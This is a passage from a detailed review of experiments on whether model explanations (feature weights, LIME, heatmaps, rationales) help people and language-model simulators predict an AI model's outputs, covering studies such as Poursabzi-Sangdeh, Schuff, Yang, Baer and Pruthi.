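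For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, the result is $1,015,000. A second version of the model used the same figures for bathrooms and floor area but added six features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same price when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Everyone therefore had the same numbers to predict, and only the presentation of the model differed.

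The first experiment had 1,250 Mechanical Turk workers, 998 of whom saw a model. After training on ten apartments, these 998 guessed what the model would predict for new ones. Some could see the model's coefficients throughout, and others saw only which features it used.

| | Average error with coefficients shown | Average error with coefficients hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | $132,000 | $206,000 |
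| Eight features | $261,000 | $239,000 |

The coefficients brought people's predictions much closer to the model's price when there were two features, but with eight, people who saw them did worst. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same pattern. Anyone with the coefficients and a calculator could have got every answer right in either version, so these errors measure how much arithmetic people were willing or able to do. They also show that a complete and perfectly faithful description of a model isn't enough for people to predict it accurately when using it takes eight multiplications.

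Participants in this test could see the explanation, but a pilot for a later experiment gives a hint about learning. Participants in the pilot estimated an apartment's price before they saw the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-feature formula with earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that they had learned the two coefficients. However, they were asked to estimate the price, not to predict the model's output.

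Being able to predict the model did not help people correct it. The researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, which the formula overvalued at about $1.5 million. People who could see the coefficients gave estimates closer to this price than people who couldn't. In a fourth experiment, the difference disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual layout. This fits the researchers' suggestion that the numbers had kept people from noticing the bathrooms.

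### Explaining one output or the whole model

The price formula and the global cues describe a model's behaviour across all its inputs, whereas LIME and integrated gradients explain one output at a time. Other comparisons don't consistently show that people learn more from global explanations than from explanations of single outputs.

In *Best of both worlds* (2021), 78 people predicted whether an image model would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". One group saw a global explanation of how much each visual concept mattered to the model. Another group also saw a local explanation of each picture, and its accuracy rose significantly, to 82%. Some of this gain may be leakage, because the local explanations were for the same pictures whose labels people had to predict. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023), people made more errors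 in identifying the features that mattered after global explanations than after local ones, and they considered the global ones wordier. That study measured which features people selected, but people can name a model's main features without being able to predict its output.

How a global explanation is made also matters. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022) note in *Summarize with Caution* that many software tools build one by averaging the absolute values of local attributions, although the local methods were never meant for this. In the review model, suppose each of the four words appears in one review in ten, and an empty review is the baseline. The averages are then 0.25 for "dull", 0.20 for "great", 0.15 for "funny" and 0.10 for "slow". "Dull", which was missing from the first heatmap, is now at the top but has lost its minus sign, so a person would learn that it matters but not whether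 it raises or lowers the score. The lists in the hotel experiment kept the direction by giving separate words for "genuine" and "fake".

### Why tables and word lists might work better

LIME's effect may not differ between tables and text. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, the gains with LIME on records and on reviews were 10 points apart, but the margin of error on that difference is about 13 points. They also did not design the experiment to compare the two. The models differed, people started from a higher baseline on the records, and the edits to records changed one to three columns, which is less likely to produce nonsense than swapping words in a sentence.

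If the difference is real, a plausible reason is that features recur more often in tables than in text. Every record has the same columns, so a column such as education can turn up in many of the 16 explanations, even though LIME listed only five features in each. A word that occurs in one sentence in a hundred has an 85% chance of not appearing in any of 16 explained sentences, and seeing it once helps only if it appears again in the test. A word's effect can also change with its neighbours, as the effect of "not" does before "bad" and "good". None of these experiments varied how often features recurred while keeping the model the same, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

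The effect of the number of features is better supported, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues assigned that number at random and kept the predictions the same. They tested a linear formula that people could consult, so the result may not hold for heatmaps that people have to remember, though it is hard to see why relying on memory would make eight numbers easier. Recent studies of tables tend to use small ones. *CoAX* (2026) studies how people read LIME and SHAP explanations of wine, forest and income data, with only five columns in each dataset. It includes a simplified explanation that replaces negative scores with zero, which in the first example review would hide that "slow" counted against the film.

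Arora and colleagues' results weaken the case that people failed on text because they forgot what they had seen. Each test review came straight after two training reviews, and people still couldn't predict the models. These participants may have forgotten less than Hase and Bansal's students but had too little to learn from. Twenty highlighted reviews show the weights of only the words they contain, whereas the list of cues summarised BERT's behaviour on thousands of reviews in 40 words.

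The hotel experiment tested what the list added by showing one group the imitation's highlighting with the list and another group the highlighting without it. In the test, the group that had seen the list flipped about 10 percentage points more labels, with a margin of error of about the same size. The experiment can't show which property of the list was responsible. The list was short, it appeared with every training review, and people working at home could have written it down. It also contained words that were not in the review. Highlighting shows people which words to remove, but someone trying to make a "fake" review look genuine can also add words, and needs to know which ones the model associates with "genuine". In the test, about 18% of the insertions by people who had trained with the list included one of its words.

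## How people read heatmaps, and whether accurate ones help more

A person looking at a highlighted review has to judge from the colours how much each word mattered, then work out what this reveals about the model. People can go wrong at either step, even when the heatmap is accurate. Most prediction tests measure only the end result, so they can't show which step failed.

### How much did this word matter?

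Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested the first step, reading the heatmap, on its own. They showed 50 Mechanical Turk workers 150 short sentences from English reviews. They shaded the words lighter or darker red at random, differently for each worker, but presented the shading as the explanation of a sentiment model. Workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7.

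Because the shading was random, long words were no darker on average than short ones, so workers who went by colour alone would have rated both about the same. The researchers estimated the effect of each property of a word while holding the others constant, and adjusted for some people giving higher ratings than others.

Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, as it should. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, perhaps because longer words have a larger coloured area, and then fell. They rose gradually over the 150 sentences, and words in long sentences got lower ratings than equally dark words in short ones.

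Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral words of the same shade. Schuff and colleagues think people partly answered the easier question of how important the word would be to them. One worker, unsure why punctuation would matter, gave a full stop a 3 despite its red shading. Other workers compared shades within a sentence, and one of them chose a 3 for a word that looked like the third darkest of four.

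The researchers repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, and with 60 English speakers and real integrated-gradients scores from a sentiment model. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) used the same method on Wikipedia sentences, with 64 people who saw random shading and 36 who saw SHAP scores. The table shows which properties had a statistically significant effect on ratings in four of these five experiments.

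| Property | English reviews, random shading | German, random shading | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random shading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Number of sentences already seen | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rank of the shade within the sentence | yes | no | yes | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no | yes |
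| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no | no |
| How common the word is | no | no | yes | no |

Word length, repeated exposure, capitals and grammatical role again had effects in the SHAP experiment. Only word length had an effect in every experiment. Each experiment tested eight properties, so an effect that appeared only once, such as position in the sentence, could easily be due to chance.

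It is less clear how far these effects are mistakes. There is no correct rating for a medium red, so people whose ratings rise over time may just be getting used to the scale. The effect of word length is more clearly a mistake, because it changes how important words seem relative to each other. Suppose "fun" and "hilarious" contribute equally to a review's score and have the same colour. Someone who thinks the longer word is more important will expect removing it to lower the score more. That would lead to a wrong prediction only if the score was close to the cut-off, and neither team asked people to predict anything.

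Schuff and colleagues also tried two remedies in the integrated-gradients study. Each person saw 50 sentences with ordinary shading, 50 with corrected shading and 50 with a bar chart. To correct the shading, the researchers used the first study's results to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then lightened or darkened those words. The bar charts gave every word a bar of the same width, separate from the text.

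The bar charts removed the effect of word length. With the corrected shading, word length still distorted ratings, but in a different way, and ratings no longer changed with repeated exposure. It is doubtful that the correction caused this last result, since exposure had no significant effect with ordinary shading in that study either. Most of the other effects remained with both the bars and the corrected shading, including the effect of a shade's rank, which the researchers had expected the bars to remove.

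### Neighbouring words, and heatmaps of images

People's ratings of a word's importance also depend on the colours of the words next to it. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish assimilation, where a darker neighbour makes a word seem more important, from contrast, where it makes the word seem less important. With random shading, they found assimilation when the rated word had a medium shade and its left neighbour formed a common phrase with it, as "ice" does with "hockey". Neighbours that didn't belong to the same phrase produced contrast.

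With SHAP scores, both effects came from the neighbour on the right within a phrase. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other. Two of the three significant effects with random shading were only just significant (p = .038 and .049), so the exact pattern may not replicate. Both experiments support the broader finding that people don't read each word's colour separately. Jacovi and colleagues therefore question whether explanations of text should score single words at all.

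People may not be able to tell from image heatmaps which of two concepts mattered more to a model. In an experiment from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 Mechanical Turk workers looked at sets of four images with their heatmaps and judged which of two concepts had been more important to the model. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were "very confident" about as often when wrong as when right. The low accuracy was partly due to the heatmaps themselves. Each worker saw two types of heatmap, and whenever one type led people to the right concept, the other led them to the wrong one, so the average would be near 50% even if people read every heatmap attentively.

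### Comparing the model's map with one's own

The effect of sentiment on ratings suggests that people interpret a heatmap based on what they would have found important themselves. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) turn this idea into a formula in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*. They assume that without an explanation, people expect a model to label an image as they would. In their theory, people who see a heatmap compare it with the one they would have drawn to justify each possible label. The more similar the two heatmaps are for a label, the more likely people think it is that the model chose that label.

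The formula is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a belief on new evidence. For an image x, a heatmap e and a label c,

P(c | e, x) = P(c | x) × p(e | c, x) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all the labels considered)

P(c | x) is how likely people think label c is before they see the heatmap. The other factor, p(e | c, x), measures how well the heatmap fits the label:

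p(e | c, x) = λ × exp(−λ × (1 − similarity))

The similarity is 1 if the heatmap and the drawing have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap. With d for the average drawing and i for a pixel, it is

similarity = Σ eᵢdᵢ ÷ (√Σeᵢ² × √Σdᵢ²)

The number λ sets how strongly a poor match counts against a label, and it is the only number the researchers fit to the data. The exponential comes from a law the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) explains that, under this law, people apply what they know about one thing to another less as the two seem less alike, and that this decline is usually exponential.

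In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, people at first thought that a model had labelled an image "toaster", but the heatmap convinced them, correctly, that it had chosen "quill". With invented numbers and λ = 5, the calculation could go like this:

| Label | Belief before | Similarity to the drawing | exp(−5 × (1 − similarity)) | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| toaster | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.024 | 25% |
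| quill | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.368 | 0.074 | 75% |

The formula also implies that a heatmap won't change people's belief if they would mark the same region for both labels, because the two similarities are then equal. This fits the failure of heatmaps on the red fox and the kit fox, since a person might well circle the ears to justify either label.

### The test of the theory

Yang and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. They used 89 photographs, of which an ImageNet classifier had labelled 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. Participants guessed which of two labels the classifier had given, the true one or a wrong one. A control group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and 46 others also saw a heatmap for each. In a separate experiment, 65 people outlined the region that showed the true label, and 72 outlined the region they thought had led to the wrong one. The averages of these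 outlines served as the drawings in the formula.

All six hypotheses held. Without heatmaps, people chose the true label 73% of the time, as they would if they expected the classifier to label images as they would themselves. They would also do this if they believed image classifiers are usually right, so the figure alone is weak evidence for the theory.

Heatmaps raised people's accuracy in predicting the classifier's output by about 14 percentage points on photographs the classifier got wrong, but lowered it by about 3 points on those it got right. The average gain was 8 points, but mistakes made up two-thirds of the test. With a classifier that is right 80% of the time, the same two effects would leave a gain of only 0.4 points. People could also see the heatmap for each output they had to predict, so the test measures how they read a single heatmap, which is what the theory is about,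 and not what they learn about the classifier from several. Leakage is therefore not an objection here.

The formula reproduced this pattern without any information about which labels were wrong. Yang and colleagues then compared it with three simpler or less plausible versions, testing each on photographs that they had left out when fitting λ:

| Alternative | Extra squared error compared with the full formula | p |
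|---|---|---|
| Ignores the heatmap | 0.014 | .006 |
| Compares heatmap and drawing by adding up the differences between pixels | 0.005 | .02 |
| Doesn't always count a closer match in a label's favour | 0.015 | .003 |

These results support the main idea, that people combine their expectations with a comparison of maps, more strongly than they support the details. The version that adds up pixel differences still achieves about two-thirds of the improvement over ignoring the heatmap. The last version does no better than ignoring the heatmap, so outperforming it is weak evidence for the details.

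The paper reports a correlation of 0.86 between how well the formula predicted people would do on each photograph and how well they did. This analysis was not preregistered. Some of the correlation must come from the control group's answers, which go into the formula, because people will often misjudge the same photographs with or without a heatmap.

On 33 of the 89 photographs, people predicted the classifier's output less accurately with the heatmap than without it, and the theory's formula captured such cases too. An accurate heatmap could have this effect if the model relied on a region that people associate with the other label. To use the formula on new images, researchers first need people to draw maps for those images. Yang and colleagues have not tested it on text or tables.

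### Changing only the accuracy

If people interpret heatmaps through their own expectations, making the heatmaps more accurate may not help much. Colin and colleagues found that more faithful methods were not more useful, but those methods also differed in how their heatmaps looked. According to Baer and colleagues, three earlier experiments varied correctness directly. They compared correct explanations with deliberately wrong ones, and measured how well people did a task with an AI's help, not how well they understood the AI.

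Baer and colleagues varied the correctness of the heatmaps in four steps and kept everything else the same. Their 200 participants predicted whether an AI would put a curve in class A or class B. Each curve was a random zigzag of 200 points, to which the researchers added a peak for class A or a valley for class B. The peak or valley covered 30 points and was about as large as the random ups and downs, so people could hardly pick it out without the heatmap. They also couldn't rely on what they knew about the world, as they can with huskies or film reviews.

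For the accurate heatmaps, the researchers highlighted the 30 points that decided the class and added some noise to make the heatmaps look like real feature attribution. For the others, they shifted the highlighting left or right so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered those points. Each person saw one level of accuracy throughout.

| Overlap with the decisive stretch | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | People who named the rule |
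|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Guessing would give 50%. Baer and colleagues had preregistered five comparisons between the groups, and chose 10 points, or two more errors in 20, as the size of drop they wanted to be able to rule out:

| Change in overlap | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
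|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | −6.6 points | −14.8 to +1.7 |
| 100% to 70% | −14.6 points | −22.2 to −7.0 |
| 100% to 55% | −16.5 points | −24.0 to −9.0 |
| 85% to 70% | −8.1 points | −14.2 to −1.9 |
| 70% to 55% | −1.9 points | −7.0 to +3.2 |

Less accurate heatmaps clearly made people worse at predicting the AI, which is the best evidence so far that correctness matters to people at all. The effect of the first step down, from 100% to 85% overlap, is uncertain. The researchers had planned for a standard deviation of about 17 points, but scores in the top group varied much more. With that spread, the drop in overlap would have had to lower scores by about 10 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. This is unfortunate because Baer and colleagues consider overlap differences of this size plausible between real attribution methods.

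They interpret the results as a threshold between 100% and 70% overlap, below which further errors make no difference. A simpler explanation for the flat stretch at the end is that people at 70% overlap were already within 5 points of guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A steady decline in accuracy that stops at chance (50%) would look much the same.

### Who benefited from accurate heatmaps

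People who saw fully accurate heatmaps averaged 69%, but few scored close to that. Twenty-three predicted at least 80% of the curves correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance. High scores became rarer with less accurate heatmaps, and at 70% and 55% overlap nobody scored above 75%. The spread of scores in those two groups was only slightly larger than the 11 points that coin tossing would produce. So more accurate heatmaps seem to have increased the number of people who worked out how to predict the curves, rather than improving everyone's predictions.

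Those who caught on probably did so early. The accurate-heatmap group's average was reliably above 50% by the seventh training curve, while the other three groups never got clearly above it during training.

Baer and colleagues can't explain why so many people failed with a fully accurate heatmap. Some of them may never have looked at the curve under the colours. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 of the 200 participants described only the highlighting, for example by saying that the AI focused on the hot areas, and six of those 23 had seen fully accurate heatmaps. Others may have looked at the curve and drawn the wrong conclusion, since 28 people who saw fully accurate heatmaps scored below 80%, and 22 of them named a wrong feature, such as the curve's overall trend.

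The drawback of so much control is that there was no real model. The AI's output was the true class by definition, so a heatmap that was accurate for the AI was also accurate for the task. A real model may rely on something irrelevant, and an accurate heatmap of it would then highlight a region that makes no sense to people. Yang and colleagues' theory predicts that people would often misread such a heatmap. To test this, Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately.

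The experiment had no group without heatmaps. Such a group would probably have scored close to 50%, because the zigzag hid the peaks and valleys so well, and if so, accurate heatmaps helped a lot. But without that group, it is unclear whether the heatmaps with 70% overlap were useless or drew people's attention away from the right place.

It is also unclear where a real method would fall on this scale, because researchers who work with real models seldom know the decisive region, and their deletion tests give a different kind of number. Real heatmaps can also be wrong in ways other than a sideways shift, such as scattering colour over many irrelevant places.

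### Feeling that one understands

Many people with poor heatmaps felt that they understood the AI even though they could barely predict its decisions. At 70% overlap, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and at 55% overlap, 37% did, compared with 59% of those with fully accurate heatmaps.

Baer and colleagues found that the weak overall link between people's ratings and their accuracy depended on how accurate the heatmaps were. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 among people who saw fully accurate heatmaps, but most were close to zero in the other groups. When the researchers split the group with accurate heatmaps at a score of 80%, the correlations were 0.21 to 0.33 among the good predictors and −0.15 to 0.10 among the rest.

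Part of this pattern is unavoidable. At 70% and 55% overlap, people's scores differed mostly by luck, which they had no way to rate. The same is true of people in the 85% group who scored near chance. Luck explains less of the pattern in the rest of that group, because some people did predict the AI well and most of the ratings still had almost no connection with the scores. With about 50 people in each group, though, a correlation of zero has a margin of error of nearly 0.3 either way.

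The ratings given by Hase and Bansal's students also didn't predict whether their answers were right. Asking people whether they understand a model is therefore least informative when some of them don't, which is when it would be most useful.

### Do ratings, tests and computed scores agree?

Researchers who can't afford to test what people can do with heatmaps often compare methods by ratings or by computed scores such as the deletion test. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) checked whether these measures would lead to the same choice of method as a test with people. They compared Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation, whose maps mostly trace edges. The 166 participants were not quite laypeople, since they were graduates in information or communication technology, but about half had no experience with heatmaps.

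Each participant saw one type of heatmap for 12 classes of object from ImageNet. For each class, they studied three photographs with heatmaps and estimated what percentage of such photographs the classifier labelled correctly. They then predicted whether it would label each of six more photographs correctly. At the end, they rated their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the heatmaps and the classifier. The researchers also computed seven scores for the heatmaps: three for faithfulness, two for complexity, one for how much the heatmap changes when the image changes slightly, and one for how much of the highlighting falls inside a box around the object.

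| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimating the classifier's accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Computed scores on which the method came first | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The three approaches gave different results. Ratings of satisfaction and trust didn't differ significantly between the methods. Grad-CAM did best in the tests, while guided backpropagation had the best computed scores. The results didn't support Kares and colleagues' preregistered hypothesis that guided backpropagation would do best in both the ratings and the tests.

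Grad-CAM's lead is small, and on the single photographs it was significant only against LIME. The display may also have helped Grad-CAM. The researchers laid its colours over a visible photograph, but LIME's photograph was faint and guided backpropagation had no photograph behind it, so people had to look back and forth between the heatmap and the original above it.

Everyone did badly, which is more important for the use of heatmaps. People misjudged 37% to 40% of the single photographs, while guessing would misjudge about 50%. Yet after two practice rounds, 96% had agreed that they had a good understanding of how to use heatmaps to evaluate a classifier. The study had no group without heatmaps, so even the small advantage over guessing may have come from the photographs alone.

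Kares and colleagues also checked, within each method, whether people judged the classifier more accurately on classes whose heatmaps had better computed scores. For two of the three methods, people's judgments tended to be more accurate when heatmaps did better on the deletion test or had a larger share of their highlighting inside the box. Other scores showed the opposite pattern. For example, people's estimates tended to be worse when LIME heatmaps did better on the insertion test, which adds the highest-ranked pixels back to a blurred image.

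These reversals are poor evidence that a better score makes a heatmap less useful, because the analysis rests on only 12 classes with three heatmaps each, and the classes differ in much besides their heatmaps. If people overestimate the classifier on a certain class for some unrelated reason, any score that happens to be high for that class will seem to do harm. Having many participants doesn't solve this, because they all judged the same 12 classes. The study is still good evidence that the computed scores can't replace a test with people.

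Ratings and performance can agree when people can judge the task for themselves. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues showed people only the parts of an image that a heatmap marked as most important and asked them to classify the image. Parts chosen by Grad-CAM worked well for indoor scenes and landscapes but badly for objects, while parts chosen by another method, XRAI, showed the opposite pattern. People's ratings of the parts followed the same patterns, and a neural network's performance at classifying them largely did too. People can see whether a fragment of a photograph is recognisable, but they have nothing comparable to look at when they rate their understanding of a model.

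Another reason for disagreement is that a heatmap may show something other than what its reader needs to know. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the question "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and find that existing scores mostly test answers to the first. People who have to predict which of two labels a model will choose need an answer to the second.

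## Machine stand-ins for human participants

Most experiments with people were too small to detect a modest benefit, and larger ones take a lot of time and money. Some researchers have therefore replaced the participants with a machine simulator, a model that receives the inputs, outputs and explanations a person would and predicts what the explained model will do. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) note that a machine can learn from thousands of examples, while Hase and Bansal's students had only 16 or 32. Pruthi and colleagues also worry that people's preconceptions interfere with predicting a model, though language models also have preconceptions.

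### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

A simulator that sees the explanation during the test can exploit leakage just as a person can. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that even free-text explanations written by humans gave away the answer about 85% of the time on commonsense questions and about 97% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

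Their simulator, a language model called T5, predicts each output three times: from the input and the explanation, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. If the last prediction is right, the explanation counts as leaking. They then measure the benefit separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and average the two:

gain = accuracy from input and explanation − accuracy from input alone

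LAS = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose a simulator predicts a model's outputs for 100 film reviews, and 80 of the explanations leak.

| Explanations | Reviews | Right from input alone | Right from input and explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 56 (70%) | 76 (95%) | 25 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 (60%) | 13 (65%) | 5 points |
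| All | 100 | 68 (68%) | 89 (89%) | 21 points |

The leakage-adjusted score is (25 + 5) ÷ 2 = 15 points. It is lower than the overall gain of 21 because it gives the 20 non-leaking explanations the same total weight as the 80 leaking ones.

Adjusting for leakage can change whether an explanation method appears to help. With one method's explanations, T5 correctly predicted 93.7% of the outputs on the sentence task, but the leakage-adjusted score was −15.8 because the explanations that didn't leak tended to make T5's predictions less accurate. Human-written explanations scored +4.3 on the same task and +14.7 on the commonsense questions.

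However, leaking explanations still get half the weight in the score. Suppose 99 of 100 explanations name the output and raise accuracy from about 70% to 100%, while the last one changes nothing. The score is again (30 + 0) ÷ 2 = 15. Pruthi and colleagues raise this objection and add that the score is undefined if every explanation leaks, because the non-leaking group is then empty.

To check T5 against people, three of the researchers took the simulator's role on 600 examples. They and T5 agreed fairly well on which explanations leaked (a rank correlation of 0.53) but less well on which ones helped (0.29). In 159 cases, an explanation corrected a wrong prediction by T5. It did the same for the human in only 50 of these cases and made no difference in 104, often because the human could already predict the output from the input.

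Hase and colleagues call the correlation of 0.29 moderate and take it as support for using T5. It is weak support for replacing laypeople, because the humans in this check were experts who had designed the test. Crowdworkers only rated explanations. Their ratings had no clear relationship with the leakage-adjusted score, but were higher for explanations that gave away the output.

### Explanations only during training

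Pruthi and colleagues avoid leakage by providing explanations during training but not during the test. They call the explained model the teacher and the simulator the student. One student learns from inputs and the teacher's outputs, and another also gets explanations. Both then predict the teacher's outputs for new inputs, and the difference in their accuracy measures the benefit of the explanations.

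In the main experiment, the teacher was a neural network that classified film reviews with 93.5% accuracy. In every training review, each attribution method marked the 10% of words it ranked highest. The researchers tried two ways of teaching the student with these marks. In the first, training pushed the student's attention towards the marked words. In the second, the student also had to learn to predict which words were marked. The table shows how often two kinds of student matched the teacher after training on 1,000 reviews in the first way.

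| Words marked in training | BERT student | Smaller, older type of network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 78.2% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 78.2% |
| A code for the output | 82.8% | 68.0% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 79.5% |
| Gradients | 91.6% | 79.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 80.8% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 81.1% |

The code marked the first tenth of the review if the output was positive and the second tenth if it was negative. In Treviso and Martins's test, a listener who knew the code could recover every output. Here the code made both students worse, because the marks were unrelated to the words that mattered and the students didn't see them during testing.

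The ranking of the methods was fairly stable across students and training methods, with an average rank correlation of 0.52. LIME did poorly, although it had the best scores for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the common computed tests of faithfulness. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that those tests favour LIME because they delete words from the input, as LIME does.

Attention, the best method in most of the comparisons, added only 2 or 3 points after 1,000 explained reviews, and the people in the hotel-review experiment saw just 20 reviews. Unless people learn much faster from highlighting than these networks do, a similar benefit would be hard to detect in any of the human studies.

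The gain may also come partly from the student becoming better at recognising sentiment in film reviews generally. The teacher was usually right, so this would make the student match it more often. In a separate experiment with 600 reviews and no model to explain, passages that humans had marked raised a student's accuracy at predicting human labels from 75.5% to 81.5%. A balanced test set would better show whether highlighting also helps students predict a teacher's mistakes.

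Pruthi and colleagues used a balanced test in a version with 30 crowdworkers, who saw 40 reviews with explanations and then predicted the model's outputs for 20 reviews without them. Ten people saw words chosen by attention, ten saw words chosen by LIME and ten saw random words. If their scores varied as much as those in Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment, comparing groups of ten would reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more, so this version is too small to show whether people would rank the methods as the networks did.

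More recent work gives another reason to doubt that they would. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) fed attributions from translation models into the attention layers of smaller student models. Attention was again among the most useful methods, and most gradient methods helped less. However, the students also received the attributions during the test, and the researchers had computed these from the finished translation, so they could have leaked information about the answer.

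They also trained a separate network to reproduce each method's attributions. The methods this network imitated most accurately were the ones that helped the students most. The network and the students were both transformers, the type of network behind most language models, so a method may score well partly because its attributions suit a transformer. People might find other attributions easier to use.

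### Predicting answers about a passage

Language models can act as simulators without special training, because they can read the examples and explanations in a prompt. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to predict the answers that three smaller language models, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, give to questions about Wikipedia passages.

The test has 1,204 pairs of questions, and both questions in a pair are about the same passage. GPT-5-mini receives the first question and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to the second question. It does this once without an explanation of the first answer and once with one. This is a form of counterfactual simulation in which the question changes and the passage stays the same.

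Some explanations came from an attribution method that alters parts of the passage and measures the effect on the answer. These explanations used a fixed template to name the most influential sentence, word, or both. The models also wrote explanations, either reasoning step by step before answering or justifying the answer afterwards. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

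| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| That sentence and word together | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Sentence and word, rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

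One example shows why single words didn't help. When a model correctly answered that Arthur Woolf had patented a certain steam engine in 1805, the most influential word was "Arthur", which was already in the answer and gives no clue to how the model would handle another question.

The benefit of whole sentences is harder to interpret. The prompts printed in the paper include the questions and the first answer but not the passage, so a quoted sentence gives GPT-5-mini text it would otherwise lack. A randomly chosen sentence raised accuracy by 4.5 points for Llama-3, so the other 12 points of the 16.9-point gain depend on which sentence is shown. But a sentence that mattered for the first question may also be more likely to help answer the second, whichever model is answering. Showing GPT-5-mini the passage both with and without the explanation would separate these effects.

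The result also depends on the wording and on the simulator. Adding the most influential word to the sentence cut the gain for Llama-3 by nearly half. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the simulator, the sentence alone added only 3.9 points for Llama-3, while step-by-step reasoning still added 17.9.

The researchers tested how much of the benefit from reasoning was specific to the model by giving GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another model's answers. Each column in the next table shows results for a single predicted model.

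| Whose reasoning GPT-5-mini saw | Predicting Llama-3 | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3's | +24.0 | +16.3 | +20.1 |
| Mistral's | +19.0 | +18.4 | +21.8 |
| Qwen2.5's | +22.8 | +17.4 | +22.3 |

Another model's reasoning helped GPT-5-mini between 79% and 98% as much as reasoning from the model it was predicting. Most of the gain therefore came from information about the passage and the questions, and at most 5 points came from anything specific to the predicted model.

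The researchers also ran a test like that of Pruthi and colleagues, in which a small language model learned from the explanations and then worked without them. None of the attribution-based explanations raised its exact-match accuracy by more than 0.2 points, and some lowered it by about a point. Step-by-step reasoning added 15.3 points for Llama-3 but only 3.3 for Mistral. As in the hotel-review experiment with people, highlighting clearly helped while the explanation was visible, but the benefit disappeared once it was removed.

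### Getting the answer without the explanation

A language model may be good enough at the task to predict most outputs without an explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, from September 2026, tests this with four simulators and three kinds of explanation: attributions, free-text rationales, and "concepts", which are groups of related words that the explained model appears to use. The explained models classify texts such as film reviews, news stories and short biographies. Each test set is balanced between correct and incorrect outputs, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score only 50%.

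In the most basic condition, the simulators received only a task description and the class names. Without any examples of the model's behaviour, they still predicted more than 70% of its outputs on several datasets. To do that, they must have matched at least 40% of its errors, presumably because they and the model misclassify some of the same texts. A balanced test set doesn't fully protect against this overlap.

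Adding examples and explanations often left the simulators' predictions unchanged. Any two versions of the prompt led to the same prediction for 77% to 90% of the texts. On one set of film reviews, simulators given no examples produced the true label more than 90% of the time but matched the explained model only about half the time, because they were classifying the reviews rather than predicting the model. Simulators generally scored lower when told to reproduce the model's output even if they disagreed with it.

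Explanations made little difference to the simulators' accuracy. Concepts usually added 1 to 3 points, and attributions produced a significant gain with only one of the four simulators. Another, Llama-3.1, did worse with most explanations than with none. LIME came first among ten attribution methods, but by less than half a point. None of the 45 pairwise differences between methods was significant, so a developer can't use such a test to choose which heatmap to show people.

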